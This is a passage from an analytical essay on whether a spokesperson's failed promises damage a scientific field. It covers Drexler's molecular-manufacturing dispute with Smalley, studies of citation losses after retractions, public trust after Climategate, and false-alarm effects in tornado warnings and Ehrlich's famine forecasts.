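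Smalley also claimed more than he had shown. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea could not work, which does not follow. At least one reaction was also possible. In 2000 a group of physicists had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a needle fine enough to move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

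### "You and people around you have scared our children"

Smalley ended by describing a talk he had just given to about 700 school pupils near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the best 30. Almost half of these assumed that tiny robots could copy themselves, and most of the writers feared that such robots would spread around the world. Smalley told Drexler that he and his circle had scared children with a monster that would never exist, and asked other chemists to help him reassure them.

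A few months later The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, objected that whether an idea frightens children has no bearing on whether it is true. Smalley still had some evidence that a spokesperson's frightening ideas can damage a field, since the pupils had taken in the alarming part of the story more readily than the chemistry. Drexler, who had always presented the dangers as a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, thought Smalley was the one putting the field at risk. He warned that false assurances of impossibility would eventually expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash".

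### The study that Congress dropped

By then Drexler had lost in Congress. On 8 May 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill authorising $2.135 billion for nanotechnology over three years, according to Space Daily's *House Approves Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). The House wanted a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda. The final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), dated 3 December, instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

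In self-assembly, molecules settle into a pattern on their own, as water molecules do when they freeze. Companies were already using it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. An industry newsletter compared the new study to asking whether a sharp knife could sharpen a stick. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology, quoted the comparison.

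The change was deliberate. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented mainstream nanotechnology companies, told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. Yet its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a plot as a fantasy of bloggers and "denizens of their mom's basements". He said the study was dropped because neither Congress nor legitimate scientists had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (Foresight Institute, *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*). Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology replied in Nanotechnology Now (2003) that nobody could judge the potential impact of molecular manufacturing without studying it.

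The printed exchange with Smalley cannot have caused the change, because it appeared two days before the Act became law. Smalley's earlier campaign may have contributed, but the documented pressure came from companies selling products such as stain-resistant trousers and better sunscreen. They had little to gain from sharing a name with a technology that many people associated with the end of the world.

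Congress authorised about $810 million for 2005, rising to just over $1 billion for 2008, for a total of $3.68 billion. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy accounted for 87% of it. These sums were ceilings, since Congress votes the actual money separately. Nothing in the Act prevented an agency from funding mechanosynthesis, so Drexler lost an official study of his ideas but no existing funding. Congress had removed the study of whether anyone could build self-replicating machines, but it still asked for advice on their risks, listing "self-replicating nanoscale machines" among the topics for a second study, on the responsible development of nanotechnology.

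The New Atlantis argued that Drexler's vision had attracted the money. During the House debate on 20 November, Representative Michael Burgess had looked forward to "an age of self-replication", and The New Atlantis doubted that anyone would vote billions for products as modest as better trousers. That is plausible, but one enthusiastic speech doesn't show how Congress would have voted without Drexler. He was also far from the only person making extravagant promises. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* quotes another speaker who promised a world in which "you could never be hungry, never be sick".

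### The 2006 review

Molecular manufacturing still got an official hearing. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, formed a committee for the study of self-assembly and held a workshop in February 2005. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee readily concluded that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices. It then chose to go beyond its instructions and consider systems that could build complicated products with molecular precision.

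The committee had a technical reason for going further. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious error rises with the number of parts, until almost every product is defective. Building something very complex therefore requires additional methods, such as restricting how the parts can move or removing faulty components between stages. Drexler proposed a system of that general kind.

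The committee found that Drexler's arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge", which suggests it did not consider them pseudoscience. But it found his ideas hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key steps. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it with existing tools. The committee would not predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would work or how often they would make mistakes. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments connected to the long-term vision.

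The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets for space travel and to recent studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads into orbit. Drexler's supporters usually mention only Tsiolkovsky. The first satellite was launched 54 years after his paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison is no evidence of whether molecular manufacturing will be achieved.

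Both sides could cite the review in their favour. The Foresight Institute presented it as a call for experiments towards molecular manufacturing, but a sceptic could just as fairly quote the committee's finding that the idea did not yet amount to "a research strategy or a research plan".

### Who was harmed

Smalley feared that Drexler's warnings would cost other nanotechnologists their funding, but they did not. Mainstream researchers gained from the attention Drexler had attracted, as Foresight's conferences show. The first, in 1989, had about 150 participants, and more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's assemblers. The 1998 conference had about 300 participants, more than half of them from companies, universities or government laboratories, and the keynote speaker was Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics. Smalley, who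 had attended two of the conferences in between, told MIT Technology Review that Drexler's books had had a tremendous effect but that Drexler was "now almost a bystander".

Drexler himself lost a great deal of standing. A *Wired* profile by Regis (2004), *The incredible shrinking man*, called him "an industry outcast" in its subtitle. Small groups kept working on molecular manufacturing, mostly with money from philanthropists, but it never attracted significant public funding.

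In the AI winter, basic researchers funded by DARPA lost funding because of other people's promises. Their equivalents in nanotechnology are hard to find. Most of the people who suffered with Drexler, such as the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, were promoting the same idea. The most likely victims of a spillover would be chemists who might have tried mechanosynthesis on a small scale but stayed away because of its reputation. Nobody has counted them, and there may have been very few.

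### Outreach and contempt for the neighbours

Muehlhauser suspects that early publicity and contempt for neighbouring sciences held the field back. Chemists resented that an idea with no compelling scientific backing got more attention than their own results, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought Drexler's supporters a lot of money. Chemists were also the scientists those supporters most needed to recruit.

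Drexler's behaviour at the 1998 conference supports the second part of this diagnosis. Speaking to some of the most respected chemists and physicists in the field, he opened by recalling that Marvin Minsky, his mentor at MIT, had recommended rudeness as a way of advancing science. He called magazine articles about him "attack pieces" and said there was no real controversy, because nobody had produced a technical criticism that stood up. He also championed cryonics, the freezing of the dead, which many of the researchers found embarrassing.

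The charge that Drexler went to the public first is only partly fair, because he had published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*. But one paper was little basis for a book about the future of civilisation, and his full analysis came out six years after the book. A writer in the Whole Earth Review (1990) was already referring to "today's cult of Nanotechnology".

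Congress dropped the study in 2003, before any of the expected dates for assemblers had arrived, so its decision did not follow a broken promise. Readers usually take *Engines of Creation* to predict assemblers within about thirty years, or by 2016. The Foresight Institute says that its founders generally avoided dates and that Drexler made his clearest early statement in 1994. He said that people counting on the benefits should cautiously plan on 20 years, or 2014, while people worried that a rival might get there first should plan on 10, or 2004. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought 2025 the most likely year. All of these dates have now passed without an assembler.

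Funders' loss of confidence after a failed promise, which caused the AI winter, therefore can't explain why Drexler lost his audience. The alarm over self-replication and the quarrel with the chemists fit the timing much better. The missed dates may help explain why he hasn't regained that audience.

### An idea "rounded to false"

Drexler blames the damage to his proposal's reputation on the way the idea spread. In his essay *When Ideas Round to False*, he argues that complicated ideas lose their conditions and mechanisms as people repeat them, and that the simple version is sometimes false even though the original was true. Experts then attack the false version, often with an equally crude refutation, and the public concludes that they have refuted the original. His main example is his own proposal, in which "guiding chemical reactions" became "building atom by atom", and then robots stacking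 atoms with tiny fingers. Chemists were right to reject the robots, he says, but people took this as a rejection of all precise nanoscale machinery. He thinks the reputational damage has persisted despite facts that should have repaired it.

Drexler also complains in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that people seeking money for nanomaterials research "hijacked" the word "nanotechnology". He did popularise it, but the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining, which is closer to the mainstream meaning than to Drexler's.

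The account of rounding explains Smalley's 2001 article well, but it understates Drexler's responsibility. *Engines of Creation* describes machines bonding atoms together, "adding a few at a time to the surface of a workpiece". In 1999 Merkle, a director of the Foresight Institute, still thought that self-replicating assemblers with robotic arms moving atoms were the most likely route to the goal. Journalists and chemists had to distort these ideas only a little to arrive at the cartoon. By 2003 Drexler had a more careful version, but he was asking people to disregard the version that had made him famous.

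His account is close to the stigma view, and some evidence supports it. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that people had once been able to discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. Modzelewski's insults were also meant to make the subject embarrassing. But the stigma was weaker than the one around cold fusion. The 2006 committee treated the idea with respect, and Philip Moriarty, a physicist working in Britain, got a grant to test parts of it.

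### Experiments or funds

Moriarty is the sceptics' favourite example. A few years after the review, Adam Keiper argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a shift in government funding had sidetracked molecular nanotechnology. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that the back-room politics might well have happened, but asked why more supporters had not done what Moriarty did. Merkle and his colleague Robert Freitas had kept publishing huge volumes of theory. Meanwhile, in the middle of a financial crisis, Google and NASA had found money for Singularity University, which taught people about the future such technologies might bring.

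One British grant is weak evidence of what an American chemist could have got from an agency whose leaders found the subject embarrassing. But Drexler himself gave the sceptics better evidence in his 1998 speech, when he joked that no federal agency had ever turned him down because "I haven't applied for any" grants. Politics can't have been the only obstacle if the best-known advocate had not asked for public money in the twelve years after his book.

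Drexler also describes a technical obstacle in his recent writing. In the 1981 paper, he proposed starting with proteins, which fold into precise shapes and can act as small machines. Researchers who could design proteins at will would use them to build devices that held reactive molecules in place, and then use those devices to build better ones. But designing proteins turned out to be very difficult. Drexler now says that AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer programs that generate designs have removed this obstacle "after 40 years of disappointing progress". He adds that many steps remain, including several more generations of materials and devices.

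If the difficulty of protein design held up the route for forty years, the loss of the 2003 study probably delayed it much less than Drexler's supporters believed at the time. A well-funded programme might have found another route or improved protein design sooner, but nobody can tell. The recent advances don't settle Drexler's argument with Smalley. Proteins do their chemistry in water, where Smalley agreed that molecular machines could be precise. He doubted that anyone could use them to develop machines that build with silicon or steel, and no experiment has yet shown that this is possible.

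## Whether damage spreads from a person to a field

We can't know how nanotechnology would have developed without Drexler. Retractions, in which journals withdraw published papers, come closer to an experiment because there are many of them and each has a date. In one of the best-known cases, the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang reported in *Science* in 2005 that his team had isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The journal retracted the paper within a year, and investigators later found fraud and embezzlement. South Korea's government cut its investment in stem cell research for five years. Some researchers in other countries left the field, and others avoided everything in Hwang's paper, including methods that later proved promising.

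### Measuring the loss

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such damage is typical by studying 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009. The team identified adjacent work with the US National Library of Medicine's search tool, which finds articles on the same narrow subject. The tool relies on terms from a fixed list that professional indexers assign to almost every biomedical article. The team kept only articles published before the retraction, because their quality could not have changed afterwards, and dropped any that shared an author with the retracted paper.

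Citations to most papers decline with age, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the damage. The team therefore used matched controls, which were the articles printed immediately before and after each related article in the same issue of the same journal. Suppose that a related article and its neighbours each received 10 citations a year before the retraction. Afterwards the neighbours receive 8 and the related article 7.5. The related article has lost 25% of its citations, but most of that is ordinary ageing. The loss to explain is the difference between 7.5 and the 8 it would probably have received:

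1 − (7.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 6%

The real figure was close to this invented one. About 60,000 related articles lost an average of 5.7% of their citations, relative to about 110,000 controls. The retracted papers themselves lost 69%. The two groups of articles had followed the same trend before the retractions, which makes it more likely that the retractions caused the gap. The gap kept growing, with no sign of recovery after ten years. The loss was small for any one article, but it added up to about 75 citations for an average field, roughly as many as one of its more influential papers receives.

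Articles published in the three years before the retraction lost citations, while older ones were almost unaffected. Articles that had cited the retracted paper lost about 15%, but those it had cited gained about 6%, probably because researchers who stayed in the field returned to better-established work. Related articles lost about 14% in the most active quarter of fields, measured by their share of recent papers, and 3.4% elsewhere. If the same pattern holds outside biomedicine, a field is most exposed during a boom, when its spokespeople are also likely to promise the most.

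Azoulay and colleagues also compared whole fields. The number of new papers fell by about 27% relative to control fields, and funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fell by about 74%. The funding figure may overstate any withdrawal of NIH money, because the team counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. If a grant's holder switched to another subject, the grant dropped out of the count even if the NIH kept funding it in full. The fields were also very small, averaging about four new papers a year, so a 27% fall meant losing roughly one.

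The damage may not go much further than this. A separate comparison of retracted and unretracted work across several disciplines found clear losses for the papers and their authors, but no sign that the penalty spread through the wider scholarly community. A retraction can hurt people working on the same narrow question without harming a whole field such as cell biology.

### Learning or stigma

These losses could occur because scientists learn that a subject is less promising than they had thought, or because they fear, as the stigma view holds, that colleagues will think less of them for staying in a tainted field. The first seems to have happened after Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs published fraudulent results about spectacular transistors made from organic materials. Later work suggested that his materials could not produce the effects he reported.

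The reasons for the retractions help separate the two. In 202 cases the findings were still valid, for instance because a publisher had printed the same article twice, and adjacent work lost no citations. In 289 cases the retraction left the findings in doubt, and adjacent work lost 8.7% of its citations. In the largest group, 589 cases, the results were unusable, and the loss was 6.2%. Within this group, adjacent work lost 7.8% of its citations when the authors had deliberately deceived their readers, but had no measurable loss when they had made an honest mistake.

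A contaminated sample leaves other scientists with as little to build on as an invented one, so the loss of the result can't explain this difference. Stigma can explain it, but so can reasonable suspicion. Someone who discovers that one laboratory invented its data may wonder whether others did too, or whether anyone could have got such results honestly. An honest mistake usually gives little reason to doubt other laboratories.

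Azoulay and colleagues found a better test by comparing citations from scientists at companies with citations from academics. Company scientists have less reason than academics to worry about their standing among colleagues, and a stronger incentive to pursue anything that might become a product. They stopped citing the retracted papers as completely as academics did. But their citations to related articles fell by only 0.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while academics' citations fell by 5.3%.

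If the adjacent work had become less reliable, companies risking money on it should have avoided it too. Company scientists do more applied research, which might explain the gap, but the gap remained among articles that no patent had ever cited. This is the best quantitative evidence for the stigma view, but it is indirect because nobody asked the scientists why they had stopped citing their colleagues.

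### Whether fame makes it worse

Spokespeople are prominent, but there is only weak evidence that prominence increases the damage to a field. Related articles lost 8.0% of their citations when the retracted paper was among the most cited quarter and 3.9% when it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fields also lost more citations when the culprit was the first author, often a student or junior researcher, than when the culprit was the head of the laboratory. That may be partly because junior culprits were more likely to stop publishing in the field.

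Fame has a clearer effect on the damage to a scientist's own reputation. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, followed 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted and 759 controls who had published in the same journals at the same time. They looked only at the researchers' earlier articles on other subjects, so that a decline of the whole field would not distort the result. These articles lost 10.7% of their citations, and the loss seemed to be permanent. The loss was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after a mistake. Eminent scientists lost about as much as others after a mistake, but more after misconduct, at almost 20%.

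Bayes' theorem can produce this pattern. Suppose that colleagues think there is a 90% chance that a famous scientist's work is reliable, and a 50% chance for a less known one. An honest mistake is weak evidence, perhaps twice as likely from an unreliable scientist as from a reliable one. Proven fraud is strong evidence, perhaps 25 times as likely. The famous scientist's chance of being reliable then becomes:

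after a mistake: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.82

after fraud: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 25) ≈ 0.26

For the lesser-known scientist, the same calculation gives 0.33 after a mistake and 0.04 after fraud. A mistake lowers the famous scientist's figure by 8 percentage points and the lesser-known scientist's by 17, because a good record protects against weak evidence. Fraud lowers the famous scientist's figure more, by 64 points compared with 46, because it started higher.

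Scientists may have overreacted to fraud. Eminent scientists had fewer retractions, but misconduct accounted for about the same share of their retractions as of everyone else's. Fraud was therefore no better than error as a sign that a scientist was unreliable. If scientists did overreact, one likely reason is publicity, since newspapers report frauds by famous scientists and almost never report a contaminated sample.

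Lu, Jin and colleagues found in *The Retraction Penalty* that a single retraction reduced citations to each of an author's earlier papers by an average of 6.9% a year, including papers up to a decade old. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. Authors who report their own errors may be more trustworthy to begin with, so the self-reporting may be only part of the reason.

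The same group of researchers also compared members of the same team. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found that a retraction did little harm to the earlier work of eminent coauthors but substantial harm to that of less eminent ones, especially if they had worked with somebody eminent. (The original "Matthew effect" is the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work.) This is compatible with the Azoulay team's finding that eminent scientists suffer most from misconduct, because that study compared scientists from different teams. A famous scientist may lose more than an obscure one who commits the same fraud, and still lose less than their own junior coauthors. For a field with a prominent spokesperson, this suggests that close collaborators who have not yet made their own reputations are most at risk.

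### A retraction and a broken promise

Most of the spokespeople in the earlier cases never had a paper retracted for what they promised. Feigenbaum's campaign about Japan was not a research result, and *Engines of Creation* was a book, so no journal could have retracted it. A retraction is a formal finding, on a known date, that a particular paper is unsound, but whether a spokesperson overreached is usually disputed. The spokesperson can say that the product is late, the funding was too small or journalists exaggerated, and some of this may be true.

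Retractions harmed adjacent work at least as much when they left the findings in doubt as when they showed them to be worthless. About a quarter of the doubtful cases involved failures to replicate, the same kind of evidence that discredited cold fusion. Spillover therefore doesn't require clear proof of error, so overreach doesn't necessarily do less damage just because the evidence against it is weaker. However, even the doubtful papers had received an official notice that something was wrong with them.

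The absence of spillover after honest mistakes suggests that damage does not always spread. If a spokesperson sincerely believed a forecast that failed, and other scientists treat it like a mistaken experiment, adjacent work may lose very little credibility. The damage could be much greater if they decide that the spokesperson was lying for money. How the spokesperson responds to failure would therefore matter too, regardless of how large the promise was.

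The scale of the damage from a spokesperson's failure is harder to judge, because retraction studies count citations by specialists. A retracted paper's readers are usually a small group of experts who can see which neighbouring results depended on it, whereas most of a spokesperson's large audience cannot tell which work is affected. An outsider who has heard of only one nanotechnologist may hold that person's failure against thousands of chemists, so the effect could be wider than anything in the retraction data.

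### When climate scientists' emails leaked

Surveys can measure the reactions of outsiders, although they rarely have such good controls. In November 2009, hackers released emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in Britain, and critics presented them as proof of misconduct. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared nationally representative American surveys from 2008 and 2010 in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013). They found that belief in global warming and trust in scientists had both fallen significantly, and they attributed part of the fall to the emails.

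Trust in scientists fell mainly among people with conservative politics or strongly individualistic values. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming. The emails may have confirmed some people's existing suspicions and done little to persuade anyone else.

Without a control group, other causes are hard to rule out. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered several, including the poor economy, a new president and Congress, declining news coverage and unusual winter weather. Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford, thought scientists were overreacting. In remarks quoted by Big Think, he called a sharp drop in public regard for climate scientists since his 2009 survey "very unlikely", and pointed to people who had noticed cooler weather and concluded that warming might have stopped. But he had not yet measured trust again,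 and based his judgement on thirty years' experience of how slowly American opinion changes.

Public attention, as measured by Google searches for terms associated with climate scepticism, rose steeply after the emails' release but fell back within a few months. Sceptical bloggers' fascination with the emails, however, was still growing five years later, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014). A scandal can therefore have little lasting effect on the average citizen but still give a field's opponents material for years.

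### Failed replications in psychology

Psychologists have tested whether bad news about a discipline lowers trust in it. In the 2010s, several teams repeated well-known psychology experiments and often failed to get the original results. Anvari and Lakens (2018), in *The replicability crisis and public trust in psychological science*, told some of their 1,129 mostly European participants about these failures and told a control group nothing. Some of the informed participants also read about questionable research practices, and some of those read about proposed reforms as well. All the informed groups trusted past psychological research less than the control group did. Only the group that read about reforms trusted future research significantly less than the control group did, though the informed groups did not differ significantly from one another on this.

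Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No Replication, No Trust?*, likewise found that learning about low replicability reduced trust in psychology. They then tried to repair the damage by telling people that researchers had become more transparent, explaining why replications fail, or reporting that replicability had recovered. None of these messages significantly restored trust, although the samples were too small to rule out modest benefits.

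Both teams gave participants evidence about the discipline as a whole, which is a good reason to trust it less. Neither tested whether people would generalise from one psychologist to the rest. Their results are a benchmark for how a spokesperson's failure might affect trust in a field if the audience took that person as typical of it.

### One scientist who takes a side

Experiments on advocacy address that question more directly, because participants judge a single scientist. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in his name. IFLScience reports 1,235 participants. The post had six versions, one of which only discussed new evidence on climate change, while others advocated action to different degrees.

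One of Kotcher's co-authors described the results in The Conversation. Participants found Wilson as credible when he called for action on climate change or for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants as when he only described the evidence. He lost credibility only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants. Most types of advocacy did not noticeably affect the credibility of scientists in general. Conservatives thought less of Wilson whether or not he advocated anything.

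This is reassuring for a scientist who occasionally supports a policy, but the test was mild because Wilson was unknown, participants saw only one post, and none of the posts was openly partisan. Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Partisan statements seem riskier. When 3,700 Americans rated invented academics in online experiments, they found politically neutral ones the most credible. The more strongly an academic's posts leaned left or right, the less credible people found both the academic and the research.

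Some of the same researchers then tested advocacy on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues), and asked about the credibility of scientists as a whole. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) write in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* that both this experiment and Kotcher's suggest advocacy does harm only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial.

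Van Sebille's team ran an experiment in January 2025 with 996 Dutch adults, who read about the climate benefits of replacing garden paving with plants. Half read a neutral text by a fictional professor. The other half read a version in which he urged everyone to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was high in every version, between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and slightly higher for the advocate, but readers who worried little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible. The researchers did not ask about scientists in general, and garden paving is an uncontroversial subject.

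A scientist's conduct can also affect support for their cause. Van Sebille's team cites experiments by Attari and colleagues in which people became less willing to support a climate scientist's policies after learning that the scientist had a large carbon footprint. The footprint had no bearing on whether the policies would work. People's judgment of the scientist affected their judgment of the policies, much as when people reject a technology because they dislike its best-known promoter.

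None of these experiments followed participants long enough to show whether the effects last, and a real spokesperson may be in the news every week for years. The experiments also measured only the public's trust. The people who decide which biomedical grants to fund are mostly other scientists, who also cited adjacent work less after a retraction. A field can therefore lose funding over a scandal the public never heard about, or keep it despite a widely publicized one.

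## Whether failed predictions weaken later warnings

Unlike most retractions, a failed prediction may lead people to ignore the next warning, even if that one is right. This is usually called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stayed at home when a real wolf came because he had lied about earlier ones. Most forecasters accused of crying wolf have not lied, and some of them were not wrong.

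### Three kinds of false alarm

Some warnings are plainly mistaken. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (October 2026) describes a forecast that overpopulation would end the world on that date, which passed without the predicted catastrophe.

Other warnings concern something unlikely that then doesn't happen. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster in each of five independent cases, and that the figure is exactly right. The chance of no disaster at all is:

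0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If a forecaster warns of five independent events and correctly gives each a 10% chance, there is about a 59% chance that none will happen, and the forecaster might then look like an alarmist. It would take 29 such warnings for the chance that none came true to fall below 5%.

Quiet cases are still evidence, though often weak evidence. Suppose that a listener thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10%, as the forecaster says, or 1%, as a critic says. At 1%, five quiet cases in a row have a 95% chance, so the listener's confidence in the forecaster becomes:

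(0.5 × 0.59) ÷ (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.38

Confidence in the forecaster has dropped from 50% to 38%. It would have fallen much further if the forecaster had given a 90% chance each time, because the probability of the event failing to happen in all five cases would then have been one in 100,000.

Finally, people may act on a warning and prevent the harm. To outsiders, this can look the same as a mistaken warning, since the harm doesn't happen in either case.

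Members of the public differ on what counts as a false alarm. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked Americans who had recently been under a tornado warning to define the term. The largest group described a reasonable warning of a tornado that did not appear. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, and a few of them called it a lie.

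### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on repeated warnings, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records what follows. Its false alarm ratio is the share of warnings after which no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period. Nationally, the ratio is about 75%.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical gap between a place and the average, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. They concluded that the Weather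 Service could not reduce casualties by warning of more tornadoes if this also meant more false alarms.

Casualty records don't show why people died. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues tested one possible reason, distrust of warnings, with a large regional survey in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). People who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Their impressions partly reflected how accurate local warnings had been.

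Trainor's team asked people within a month of each storm what they had actually done. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action, yet they didn't seem to know that their counties had so many false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. The real ratio did not predict people's ratings once the team allowed for other factors.

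In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, respondents guessed that about 39% of warnings in their county were false alarms, when the real figure was almost 90%. The real figure did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. About 58% said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen next time, while 44% said it made them more critical. The most common change of feeling was relief. The researchers advised forecasters to issue a warning when they were undecided.

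### Why the tornado studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Ripberger's team recorded people's intentions, and the other two surveys asked people what they had done. Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes, which some respondents may have remembered poorly. Their respondents could also check a doubtful warning instead of ignoring it, because they had phone alerts and social media, which few people had in the years Simmons and Sutter studied. More than half said they would look for further information before acting.

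The county ratios in the later survey were also less informative than they look, because the average respondent's county had only about 13 warnings in five years. If every county had the same underlying ratio of 87%, luck alone would still give the recorded ratios a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with the actual figure of about 15. Luck could therefore explain much of the variation, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

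Simmons and Sutter's result has the opposite weakness. Places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that no statistical model captures, and some of those differences could themselves lead to deaths. Trainor's survey is also puzzling, because it is odd for false alarms to change people's behaviour without changing how common they think false alarms are. People may learn from experience without keeping count. They aren't officially told when a warning turns out to be false, and neighbours may disagree about whether a tornado that missed their houses by two miles was a false alarm or a narrow escape.

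Together, the studies suggest that false alarms somewhat weaken the response to later warnings in some places, but don't come close to eliminating it. Forecasters have still acted on the more worrying findings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, so they miss more tornadoes and give less notice.

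The Weather Service also has the advantage that about a quarter of its warnings come true, often enough to remind people why they listen. Few spokespeople share this advantage, and someone who predicts a single worldwide catastrophe has no such successes to point to.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his research on butterflies, became the best-known environmental forecaster of his time with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. The book opened with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". A revised edition changed the predicted dates to "the 1970s and 1980s". The book sold about three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

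Famines killed many people in those decades, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia for example, but far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. High-yield wheat and rice, with pesticides and machinery, raised harvests across much of the developing world in what became known as the Green Revolution. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, gives the Green Revolution most of the credit for averting the predicted famines. Its leading scientist, Norman Borlaug, agreed with Ehrlich that it had only bought time and that population growth still had to slow.

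Ehrlich had said that no programme could avert the harm he forecast, so the success of one counts against his forecast rather than making it a case of averted harm. His supporters have a better case on the longer term, because a warning that population growth will eventually do serious damage has no date by which it must come true. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) argued that the original book's basic message had become even more important.

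Some of Ehrlich's notorious statements were less definite. He once said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Taken literally, that is a 50% forecast, so England's survival is evidence against it but doesn't refute it. It was still a very bad forecast, because nothing known at the time justified those odds.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources from running short, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, they would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

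Simon was lucky in the timing of his bet with Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 periods, and the period they chose was among the 15 worst for him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, also concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a careful choice of metals.

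This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 98 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades. The terms also favoured him whenever prices moved a lot in both directions. If $200 of one metal doubles in price while $200 of another halves, the $400 basket is now worth $500 and Ehrlich wins. If both prices then return to their old levels, neither metal has become scarcer.

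This may partly explain why Hannah Ritchie got a more even result in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). She scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that each man would have won about half the time. She thinks ten years was too short to test either man's view, because recessions and politics can move metal prices a long way in a decade. The evidence so far favours Simon on the question behind the bet, since the five prices hardly changed over more than a century while annual production of copper grew 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold.

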